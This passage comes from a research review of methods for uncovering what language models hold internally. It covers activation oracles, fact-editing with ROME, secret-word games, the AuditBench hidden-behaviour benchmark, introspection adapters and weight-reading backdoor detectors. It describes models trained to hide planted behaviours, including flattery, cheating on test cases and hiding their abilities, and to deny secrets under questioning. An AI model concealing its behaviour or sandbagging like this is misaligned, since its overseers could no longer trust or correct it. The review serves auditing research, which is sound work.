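The trained verbalizer scored low on shuffled facts evidently because it worked out the name and guessed the rest, rather than answering at random. Li and colleagues took its answers about the model trained on shuffled facts and scored them against the fitting facts, which that model had never learned. A language model had chosen the fitting facts to suit the names, so they are in effect a list of guesses based on the name. For country, 94% of the verbalizer's answers matched the fitting facts, while 3% matched the shuffled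 facts the model had learned. The figures were 49% and 6% for music, and 42% and 1% for board games.

The verbalizer's guesses matched the countries that fit the names 94% of the time for the model trained on shuffled facts, but only 72% of the time for the model trained on the fitting facts. This difference remains unexplained. If the verbalizer recovered only the name, the two rates should have been about equal. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed something in the states that affected the verbalizer, even though it didn't pass on the planted country.

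The researchers also ran the test in reverse, fine-tuning the verbalizer on a larger set of invented people and leaving the studied model unchanged. The studied model had never seen these people or the made-up words for their countries and foods, so a verbalizer that only translated hidden states should have scored 0. The trained verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and patching scored between 0.24 and 0.50.

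Those answers can only have come from the verbalizer, but it is less clear how many were facts it had recalled about a particular person. This larger set had at most ten options per attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned the options could sometimes guess correctly, and patching allowed many guesses. The result still shows the risk of also using a model trained on "zarnikol" as the verbalizer.

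### Whether the fact was there to read

Li and colleagues used prompts such as "Thexyx Wyryx is from" to check whether the studied model had learned the invented facts. The model correctly completed 86% of the countries, 92% of the music genres and 50% of the board games. It had learned most of the facts, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain the zeros.

The hidden states may still not have contained the facts. A prompt that ends in "is from" makes the model retrieve a country, but "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" doesn't, so the model may retrieve the country only when a question requires it. Copying the state into a question put to the same fine-tuned model wouldn't show whether the state already contained the country, because that model could recognise the name in the state and retrieve the country then.

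Li and colleagues used a linear probe to look for the facts in the state at the last token. They trained it on 160 people from the larger set and tested it on 40 others, all of whom the studied model had learned about. Its accuracy ranged from 18% to 38%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common options. The trained verbalizer did about as well on the same 40 people (15% to 33%) after training on the other 160.

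The probe's result is weak evidence that the state contained the facts, so it can't show that the verbalizer missed information that was plainly there. The studied model recalled only 20% of the countries in this set, so the country scores mostly reflect a failure to plant the fact. The model recalled 78% to 97% of the other attributes, far more than the probe found. Perhaps that one state didn't contain most of the facts in a simple form, or perhaps 160 examples were too few to train a classifier on 4,096 numbers.

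This objection weakens the claim that verbalizers fail to read planted facts, but not the evidence that they guess. A verbalizer that answers "Pakistan" without finding a country in the state has given a false explanation.

Another experiment suggests that the studied model's knowledge can reach the verbalizer when the studied model is about to give the answer. The prompt listed a person's shuffled facts and ended with "Their name is". A verbalizer that had learned only the fitting facts produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, using states from the last layers. It never produced any part of the name when the studied model hadn't learned the shuffled facts either. But it never gave a full name, and Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens would be a better tool for this purpose.

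The scoring can also produce false matches, because it counts an answer as correct if the right string appears anywhere in the output. Ministral scored slightly above zero on invented facts because a right answer happened to occur inside a longer word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar rule for secret words, under which "leafy" counts as "leaf" but "foliage" doesn't. These errors are too small to explain a fall from 0.72 to 0.03, but they could matter when a method scores only a few per cent.

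The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Li and colleagues asked about a text on a New Zealand coin and added that the currency "must be" the shekel, the trained verbalizer agreed that it was. A tester who asks whether "zarnikol" is a medicine may get a yes for the same reason.

All these experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful. The trained verbalizer had learned from only one dataset of questions. Researchers working on activation oracles tried to improve on both points.

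### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on many kinds of questions so that it can answer new ones. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and for Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt for an open-model oracle gives the layer the hidden states came from, a row of placeholders and a question. After the oracle's second layer, each hidden state v changes the oracle's own state h at its placeholder:

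h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The added vector points in the direction of v and always has the same length as h, so the tester doesn't need to search for a suitable scale.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it predicted the words before or after the place in the text where a state came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive, and 64,000 asked about instructions in the studied model's system prompt. All the states came from the original model. The researchers then used the oracle on fine-tuned copies of that model without training it further, so it could not have learned the planted facts from its own training.

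The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues made their own version with 100 people and 500 texts about each, using only shuffled facts. On the open models, an untrained verbalizer answered correctly about 5% of the time, and an oracle with the full training about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, but adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference.

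These results are better than the average of about 3.5% that Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer scored on its shuffled facts, but the two studies used different people and models. Part of the gain may come from better guessing. An oracle that always names a real food will be right more often than an untrained verbalizer that gives rambling answers, even if neither extracts the planted fact. A control using the original model's hidden states for the same names would show how much of the accuracy came from the planting.

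Shuffling also doesn't remove every fact that suits a name. Several people can share a favourite, so the shuffle may give a person the same fact they had before. In the researchers' illustration, Ahmed Hassan still likes Arabic pop after the shuffle. Scoring the oracle against the original facts as well, as Li and colleagues did, would show how often it made the expected guess.

On the other hand, 14% may understate how well the oracle reads. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not be firmly represented in the hidden states. Some oracles answered the yes-or-no questions more accurately than the models they were reading. These oracles may have found information that the fine-tuned models couldn't use in that format, or fine-tuning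 may have made the models worse at answering yes or no.

A blog post about the method from Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, warns that an oracle may be too capable. For example, a studied model might represent several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. The oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the model's belief. The post adds that, at worst, oracles might make up plausible guesses. Karvonen and colleagues also note that their oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often answer with little evidence.

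### Criticisms and improvements

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for the Qwen3 models on new tasks. In one test, the studied model received a maths problem that was either complete or missing a necessary number. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning in both cases. The hidden states for each phrase differed between the two cases because the model had read different problems. For 53 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict on both versions, and it never identified the missing information.

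In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. These look like default guesses, though the researchers caution that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates.

Jakkli and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the reverse test. Qwen3 contains information about politically sensitive events in China that it has learned to avoid discussing, and an oracle made from Qwen3 contains the same information. When they asked the oracle what Qwen3 was withholding, it sometimes revealed more without any hidden states than with them. Training had apparently loosened the oracle's own censorship, so a correct answer was not evidence that it had read the information from the hidden states.

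When the researchers pushed the model's hidden states slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle did detect the change before it showed in the text. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without hidden states, as well as tasks that an oracle can't solve by recovering nearby text. PersonaQA with shuffled facts already provides such tasks, since recovering "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't reveal the answer, France.

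Bauer and colleagues tried to fix several of these faults. Their largest gain came from splitting a model's written reasoning in two and training on questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. They also trained on text the studied model wrote, read from several layers, and added the hidden states more strongly. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The answers became more specific, and the oracle got better at distinguishing identical words from different contexts.

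These tests include an item called "PersonaQA", but judging by its description, its questions are about the system prompt in use, not planted biographies. The improvement therefore doesn't update the 14% result. In an early run, a model trained on the same questions but given the text instead of the hidden states did about as well as the oracle, though the researchers don't regard this run as strong evidence.

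In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to rebuild the source text from a single hidden state and another to answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. They then train the first model to produce reconstructions that keep the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On questions about short texts that Llama-3.1-8B had processed, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.03 for patching. However, 28% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive.

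This makes errors easier to trace because a person can inspect the rebuilt text. But the goal is to recover the input, and even a perfect reconstruction of "My name is Mohammad Aziz" contains no planted fact. If the second model then answered "Pakistan", the tester would at least know that the model had guessed.

Using a verbalizer from a different model family doesn't remove the guess either, because both models would still link the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan. When Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's states, accuracy on currencies fell from 0.79 to 0.00. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* made such reading practical by training an adapter between the models.

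### Edited facts

Researchers can also change a fact the model already knows. Suppose they want it to complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium", an example from Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, does this by changing one weight matrix W in a single layer. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains, the method treats the layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. It finds the key k* for Marie Curie and searches for a value v* that makes "krypton" as probable as possible. It then replaces W by

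W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ,

where u is a vector scaled so that uᵀk* = 1. Multiplying W′ by k* now gives exactly v*. ROME chooses u so that the keys of other subjects are affected as little as possible.

The usual check is the edit score, which *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) defines as the share of cases in which the new fact is more probable than the old one. A high score isn't enough to confirm a plant. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that edits can work less well when researchers ask natural questions, let the model answer freely or make many edits in a row. Other benchmarks test whether an edit carries over to related facts. The tester should therefore also ask the edited model "What did Marie Curie discover?"

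The tester then gives a hidden state for "Marie Curie" to a verbalizer and notes whether the explanation contains the old fact, the new one or neither. The old fact is exactly what a verbalizer would say if it recognised the name and relied on its own knowledge. Exchanging the roles of the edited and original models gives two informative comparisons:

| Studied model | Verbalizer | Answer read from the hidden state | Answer from the verbalizer's own knowledge |
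|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Original | krypton | radium |
| Original | Edited | radium | krypton |

If both models are edited, the tester can't tell where "krypton" came from. The edit's known location provides another control. Below the edited layer, the two models have identical hidden states, so a verbalizer that outputs "krypton" for one of those states can't have read the edit there.

An answer that matches neither fact needs a closer look. "A scientist" is vague, but "polonium" would point to the old knowledge because Curie also discovered it, even though it isn't on the answer key.

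"Radium" is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the edited model may still contain it. Holmov and colleagues looked for weights that edits have in common. They trained one mask, a pattern of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits made with ROME or a related method, MEMIT, and tested it on 1,700 others. On three models, removing 4.5% to 15.3% of an edited layer's weights made the original fact more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of the test edits. The mask wasn't trained on those facts, so it can't have supplied them. They conclude that an edit adds a strong signal that draws the attention of later layers, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

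A verbalizer that answers "radium" could therefore be guessing from the name or reading a remnant of the old fact. The mask experiment shows only that the weights can still produce "radium", not that the patched state contains it. To tell these cases apart, testers could edit the verbalizer so that its own stored answer is a third element, such as "helium". An answer of "helium" would then indicate the verbalizer's own knowledge, and "krypton" would indicate the edit to the studied model. "Radium" would indicate either a remnant of the old fact in the studied model or an incomplete edit of the verbalizer.

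No published study appears to have run this test on a verbalizer. Holmov and colleagues cite work that trained a model to decode edits from its changed weights, which is a different task from explaining a hidden state. The closest result comes from Li and colleagues, who scored the shuffled model against both sets of facts. The expected country scored 94% and the planted one 3%. But the expected country was only a stereotype, and the studied model had never learned it as a fact about that person.

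A good score on edited facts may also overstate how well a method reads associations learned in ordinary training. The original GPT-2 XL gave the true answer an average probability of 0.045, while the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 0.87. An association this strong may be much easier to read from a hidden state.

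## Comparing the methods on the same planted secret

Scores from separate studies can't be ranked against each other. Gemma's explanations of its seven new tokens closed 83% of the gap in behaviour, and activation oracles named about 14% of the shuffled facts about invented people. The studies used different models and planted different kinds of information, and the first figure measures an effect on replies while the second is a share of facts named correctly.

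No published study appears to have tested direct questioning, neighbour reading and patching on the same codewords. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) makes a similar comparison, testing patching, trained explainers and a nearest-neighbour baseline on the same targets. However, those targets are features inside a model, and the neighbours are labelled features instead of vocabulary tokens. For a new feature v, the baseline finds the training feature with the largest dot product with v and repeats its description.

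The best available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted a secret and compared several ways of uncovering it.

### A secret word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. In the training conversations, the model gives hints and rejects wrong guesses, but the word never appears, so the model has to infer it. The researchers then tried to recover the word by questioning the model and by reading its hidden states.

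One of their tools was the logit lens. For a hidden state h from a middle layer, its output is

p = softmax(W_U N(h)).

N is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is its output table, with one row for each vocabulary token. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers applied the lens at layer 32 to every position of a reply and averaged the probabilities. They removed the words the model had written and kept the most probable of the rest.

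The other tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few of its many thousands of learned directions, called features:

h ≈ Σ a_i d_i,

where d_i is a feature's direction and a_i its strength. The researchers took the features that were strongest over the reply and looked up the word linked to each.

| Method | Right per attempt | Right at least once in ten |
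|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial questions | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Forced opening, before the game | 2% | 15% |
| Forced opening, after three turns | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 12% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 35% | 55% |

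Both internal tools clearly beat simple questions but did worse than a model that guessed from the hints alone. The tools also had more chances in the top-five rows, where ten attempts can produce 50 candidate words. The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there, which may further favour the lens if they used the same models to choose it. They put little weight on the guessing model's success because a model with a real hidden aim wouldn't give hints. That is reasonable, but the text from which the lens took its hidden states also contained the hints, so the experiment doesn't show that the lens found anything a reader couldn't.

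### Three kinds of secret knowledge

The same group tested more methods on more varied secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They trained new secret-word models, models that silently assume the user is a man or a woman, and a model that follows instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. All learned to deny or withhold the secret. A smaller model, the auditor, received one exchange plus the output of one tool and had to guess the secret.

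Of the three, the Base64 model is the closest to an opaque string. The tester has the string, a person can't read it, and it changes the model's reply, for example by making it answer in Polish. But the string's meaning comes from a public code that the original model could already partly decode. Fine-tuning taught the model to follow such strings and not mention them, so the experiment didn't plant a new meaning for each string.

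The tools included a relative of neighbour reading. It compares a hidden state, instead of the string's own embedding, with the embeddings of all vocabulary tokens and returns the closest. For the gender models it sometimes returned words for both genders, which misled the auditor. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers used the score

score(f) = average strength of f × log(1 / share of tokens on which f is active),

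which favours rare features. A feature active on 1% of tokens has its strength multiplied by 4.6, and one active on half of all tokens by only 0.7.

On ordinary requests, the lens and the autoencoder helped the auditor in most settings. The same tools gave no benefit on the original model, except a small one in the Base64 case, so they had probably detected something the training added.

When the prompts asked directly for the secret, the most successful methods used only text. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:") or had the model continue the user's side of the conversation. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 models. Nearly every method failed on the secret words. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse such a request without representing the word internally, so the word can't be recovered from its hidden states.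 Reply openings that asked for the word in another language worked better, because training had suppressed mainly the English token.

An earlier draft reported much better results for the internal tools on the secret words. The training data for that draft contained only the game, which left traces of the word throughout the model's hidden states. The tools' advantage shrank after Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

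One-word secrets also suit the logit lens, which can only return single tokens. For "reply in one sentence" it might return "short" or "single", and a tester would have to guess the rest. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of a state that represents "black hole", where such a lens shows "black" but not whether "hole" or "coffee" follows. The paper's method uses these fragments as clues for its candidate phrases. In a test on 2,400 sentences with an unstated intermediate concept, it ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on which lens supplied the fragments. A method restricted to a prepared list of concepts did so 21.7% of the time.

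Trained verbalizers can also recover secret words. As a control, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* gave the same text to three copies of each of four base models, one hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The verbalizer named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was identical, the difference must come from the models.

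### An auditing agent with different tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted secret behaviours instead of secret words. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on replies with the confession removed or KTO, a form of preference training that also penalises the original confessions.

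An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers compared ordinary chat with twelve additional tools and ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it write the start of the model's replies, generate the user's turns or have the model continue raw text did not improve on this (34.5% to 35.0%). But these tools became the best in the study when an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results at once. The success rate then rose to 58.0% with raw text continuation, 53.2% with generated user turns and 51.6% with prewritten reply openings.

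Tools that used the model's internals did worse overall. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, and they helped a great deal with some behaviours. In one group of models trained on documents, the investigator discovered opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With forced openings and the auxiliary model, it discovered the opposition in 15. Pushing the model's hidden states towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the model then often reported faults it didn't have.

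These scores depend on the investigator as well as the tool, so they are a poor guide to how much information a tool's output contains. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the investigator never used it. With a sparse autoencoder, it sometimes saw relevant features, such as one for the input format of programming contests, but still didn't work out that the model was cheating on test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

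How well text continuation works depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, it reached 86.6% after ordinary concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model trained on documents that describe its behaviour can probably reproduce something like those documents, which state the answer, when asked to continue raw text. A model that has learned "zarnikol" only from short replies has no such text to reproduce.

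The habit of praising Anthropic's researchers is triggered only when the user claims to be one, and chat alone rarely uncovered it. When the model wrote the user's turns, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested whether that claim changed the model's replies. This worked in 14 of 16 runs, even on a model trained on conversations with the loss applied only to the assistant's messages. A model may therefore produce a trigger it was never trained to write, though here the replies it was trained on may have helped by mentioning the affiliation.

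### Adapters that make a model report on itself

Instead of building a better interrogator, researchers can train the model to answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one model M, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single set of added weights A that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. If Δ_i is the weight change that planted behaviour i, training minimises the average of

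−log p(description of behaviour i | question; M + Δ_i + A).

Only A changes. A second stage uses DPO to reward accurate reports over invented ones. The method extends Goel and colleagues' adapter for hidden topics to larger models and more kinds of behaviour.

AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter as its tool, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that used the model's internals. Shenoy and colleagues produced all of these results themselves, so the 59% shouldn't be compared with the 58.0% for text continuation in the other paper.

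They also tried the adapter on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summarising model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, which included the right behaviour in 57.8% of attempts on average. The answers never mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the cipher's name appearing only in the users' messages, which the model wasn't trained to produce. A codeword also appears only in users' messages, so an adapter might leave out "zarnikol" and report only that the model sometimes answers in one sentence. Goel and colleagues' adapter likewise reported hidden topics but never the digits that triggered them. A reader of their post about the method worried that it would do worse if any word could be a trigger, since their triggers all had the same format.

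The adapter also reports behaviours that aren't there. On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of its answers described such hiding, but so did 15.8% of its answers about comparable models with other kinds of hidden behaviour. It does worse on behaviours that were in the model before the adapter's training began. For two behaviours, the share of answers that reported them fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%. The adapter may therefore do poorly on strings that acquired their meaning in ordinary training, although the original model never reported these behaviours without an adapter.

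Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that such adapters tend to memorise the models they are trained on. Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones,

θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and to ask for a description that combines both behaviours. On AuditBench's Qwen3-14B models, this raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%. These figures count single answers, whereas the 59% above counts investigations with ten guesses each, so they don't mean that the adapter is three times worse.

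The gain was largest (7.3 points) on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On models trained on documents and then with KTO, the rate stayed at about 8%. On the Llama versions, text continuation instead had its best results on models trained on documents. The training recipe alone could therefore determine which method performs better.

The difficulty of a test depends heavily on whether the tasks are new to the adapter or only the models are. In another test, Boëlle and colleagues used 90 models trained for language tasks such as translation. The adapter hadn't seen these models, but it had seen the description of every task, paired with another model trained on different examples. Grades reached 4.84 out of 5, but the adapter could earn them by recognising a familiar task, which is much easier than describing an unfamiliar one.

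### Reading the weight change itself

*LoRAcles* (2026) describes verbalizers that receive a low-rank adapter's weights as input and answer questions about what the adapter does. The method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight change into simple parts in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The researchers insert the vectors from the largest parts into the verbalizer, much as patching inserts a hidden state. They created as many as 100,000 adapters from small sets of ordinary documents and trained the verbalizer to answer questions about those documents using only the adapters' weights.

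LoRAcles are the first tools to have appreciable success at stating semantic triggers, which are conditions such as a topic or a type of request rather than fixed strings. In a small test described on the model page *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, a version trained on 2,500 adapters stated the trigger in at least one answer for 8 of 20 unfamiliar models, and in 15% of answers overall. LoRAcles also hallucinate and mostly report only the most prominent change.

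Another model page, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, shows the best-known weakness of such scores. It reports that at least one of six answers was right for 48.2% of AuditBench's models, but that only 13.1% of single answers were right. The 48.2% comes from the training checkpoint that scored highest on AuditBench itself, so it is somewhat too high. Looser paraphrases of the answer key would have multiplied the scores by another 1.3 to 2.5. An earlier version of the same verbalizer scored 0%, because the vectors it received differed up to 32-fold in scale and it never learned to use them. A rival method tested with as little tuning would also have appeared not to work.

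Simpler ways of reading weights run into similar problems. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the first part of the decomposition, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. It succeeds on 85% to 98% of AuditBench models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) read the main directions of three adapters, all trained on a text-based household game, through the output vocabulary. Most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere in every adapter. This result therefore didn't distinguish the adapters from one another, though someone who looked at only one would have taken it for a discovery.

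A last approach detects whether a model has a backdoor but can't identify the trigger or what it does. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Although its training included no backdoors, the language model separated backdoored transformers from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93 for one kind of attack and 0.81 for a mixture of four.

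### What carries over to opaque strings

In most of these experiments the investigator has to discover that a secret exists, but someone with an opaque string already knows where to look. The internal tools in AuditBench read hidden states from 50 generic prompts, in which a rare behaviour may never have been active. A tester with a string like "zarnikol" can put it in the prompt and read the hidden state at that word. This should help the internal tools, but it isn't enough by itself, because the trained verbalizers were given the invented people's names and still mostly guessed.

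The low scores for direct questions don't carry over, because the researchers had trained these models not to answer. According to a blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the concealment training, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the concealment training, which used KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Gemma wasn't trained to conceal its new tokens and often explained them well. AuditBench is therefore more relevant to a tester who suspects deliberate concealment than to one who has merely come across a strange string.

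The table lists what each method needs and where it could work. "New token" means a trained embedding in an otherwise frozen model, and "changed weights" means an existing string whose meaning is stored in the model's layers.

| Method | Access needed | New token | Changed weights | Trigger unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | Text only | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Forced openings, text continuation | Control of the raw text | Yes | Yes, best with documents | Sometimes |
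| Neighbour reading | Embedding table | Yes, but often unreadable | No, if the table was frozen | No |
| Patching | Reading and replacing hidden states | Possible | Possible, weak so far | No |
| Logit lens | Hidden states and output table | Possible | Yes, for one-word secrets | Rarely |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states and a trained autoencoder | Possible | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Activation oracle | Hidden states and a trained verbalizer | Possible | Sometimes | Rarely |
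| Introspection adapter | Weights and hundreds of training models | Untested | Yes | Effect, but not the cipher |
| LoRAcle | Weight change and thousands of training adapters | No | Yes, if prominent | Some semantic triggers |
| Khilar's token ranking | Weights of the model and a trusted original | No | Finds the string, not its meaning | Yes, in small models |
| Weight oracle | All weights of a tiny model | Untested | Detects a backdoor only | Detects, can't name it |

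Hewitt and colleagues changed only the new token's embedding, so methods that read weight changes have nothing to read. On models whose weights were changed, patching came closest to success in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. There, a tool that relied partly on patching helped an investigator identify the subject of a model's training, which is a broader target than the meaning of one string.

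### A protocol for a fair comparison

A study that settled the question would put every method to the same codewords under the same conditions. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Plant the codewords in more than one way.** Half could be new tokens in a frozen model and half existing strings in retrained weights, with the same set of meanings in each half, since each kind of plant favours different methods. None of these models should learn to conceal anything. If concealment is of interest, it needs a separate group with the same meanings.
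2. **Fix one answer key.** The researchers test what each model learned before they run any explanation method, and use the resulting key for all of them.
3. **Tune every method equally.** Each method gets the same development codewords and the same number of trial settings, whether these are question wordings for direct questioning or layers and scales for patching. Someone who knows the method well should do the tuning.
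4. **Hold out strings and meanings.** The test codewords play no part in choosing settings or checkpoints. For trained methods, their meanings must also be absent from the training descriptions.
5. **Ask for one answer.** Every method returns a single explanation or "I don't know" for each codeword, in the same number of words. The judge doesn't know which method produced it.
6. **Swap the models.** Each method also explains the same string, in the same prompt, using a model in which that string has a different planted meaning or none. A method that gives the same explanation every time has read nothing specific to the plant.
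7. **Score the raw output and the final guess separately.** If an investigator uses the tools, this shows whether a failure lies in the tool or in how the investigator used it.

Because both methods are tested on the same codewords, the researchers can compare them on the cases where only one is right. Suppose that, out of 40 test codewords, direct questioning explains 24 correctly, patching explains 18, and both explain 15. Then only questioning is right in 9 cases, and only patching is right in 3. If the methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the correct one in each of those 12 cases, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time. Questioning's lead of 15 percentage points would therefore be weak evidence that it is the better method. With 160 codewords and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 12, and one at least that uneven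 would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

The study should also report the resources each method needs, separately for preparation and use. Direct questioning needs almost no preparation. An introspection adapter needs hundreds of fine-tuned models to train, but can then be used quickly on any other model fine-tuned from the same original. AuditBench's investigator uses 25,000 tokens per run, or about 290 million for the whole comparison. The verbalizers in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* write about 130 tokens for each position they explain, so a long transcript requires many tokens. On three of that paper's four datasets, though, explaining only 5% of the positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, kept 95.8% of the success rate. A single opaque string has only a few positions to explain, so the resources needed for preparation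 are likely to matter more.

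## Detecting answers guessed from the look of the string

A correct explanation of a codeword can still be a guess. If researchers plant the meaning "mention a medicine" on "zarnikol", a method that reads nothing from the model may get the answer right because the word looks like a drug name. To detect such guesses, testers need to know what models infer from an unfamiliar string, and they need cases where the string's appearance suggests a different answer from its planted meaning.

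### What models infer from form alone

People associate invented words with meanings. Most, for example, call a pointed shape "kiki" and a rounded one "bouba". In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such associations in four models that accept both text and audio. They built 2,930 invented two-syllable words, leaving out any that appeared in pronunciation dictionaries for English, French, Japanese or Korean. For each word, the models chose between opposites, such as sharp and round or fast and slow. The answer key came from earlier experiments in which people rated invented words. Those ratings gave an average association for each type of speech sound. The researchers averaged these values over the four sounds in each word and dropped cases without a clear leaning.

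The models' average score beat the 0.50 baseline on 13 of 19 pairs of opposites. That count is weak evidence by itself, because 19 coin tosses would give 13 or more heads about 8% of the time. However, the models did well on sharp versus round, the pair with the best-known effect in people. Overall, their resemblance to people was limited. The highest correlation between a model's scores and human scores across the pairs was 0.58, for one of the smaller models.

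Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, found a similar partial match in BERT. They trained a small network to take BERT's vector for a word and predict how strongly people associate the word with each of 11 senses and body parts. They then applied the network to invented words and asked 281 students which ones best suited each category. The predictions correlated with the students' choices in 6 of the 11 categories, including hearing (0.69). One of the invented words with the highest predicted scores for hearing was "crilollering", which contains most of "hollering", so some of these associations may come from pieces of real words rather than from sound.

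An experiment with invented Italian words found much less sensitivity to form. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five language models two tests in Italian that people had already taken. In one test, the model was given a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the other, it was given an invented word and chose between two real words. The score was how often the model's choices matched those of individual people, 60 for each test.

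When both options were invented words, the five language models agreed with people 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, and only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt reliably beat 50%. That combination used Minerva-7B, the only one of the five trained with Italian as a primary language. FastText, a much simpler model that represents a word by its overlapping groups of letters, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. When the options were real words, four of the five language models beat chance with at least one prompt, and the best reached 59.7%, close to fastText's 58.1%.

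Even a model that always picked the majority's answer would match individual choices only about 70% of the time, because people often disagreed, typically splitting about 71 to 29. The comparison favours fastText, because the test designers had used it to select the words. Still, in the test with invented options, people clearly responded to something in the words that the language models mostly missed.

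Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be responsible. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian diminutive ending. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a meaningful part of the word. Another possible reason is that most of the models were trained on relatively little Italian.

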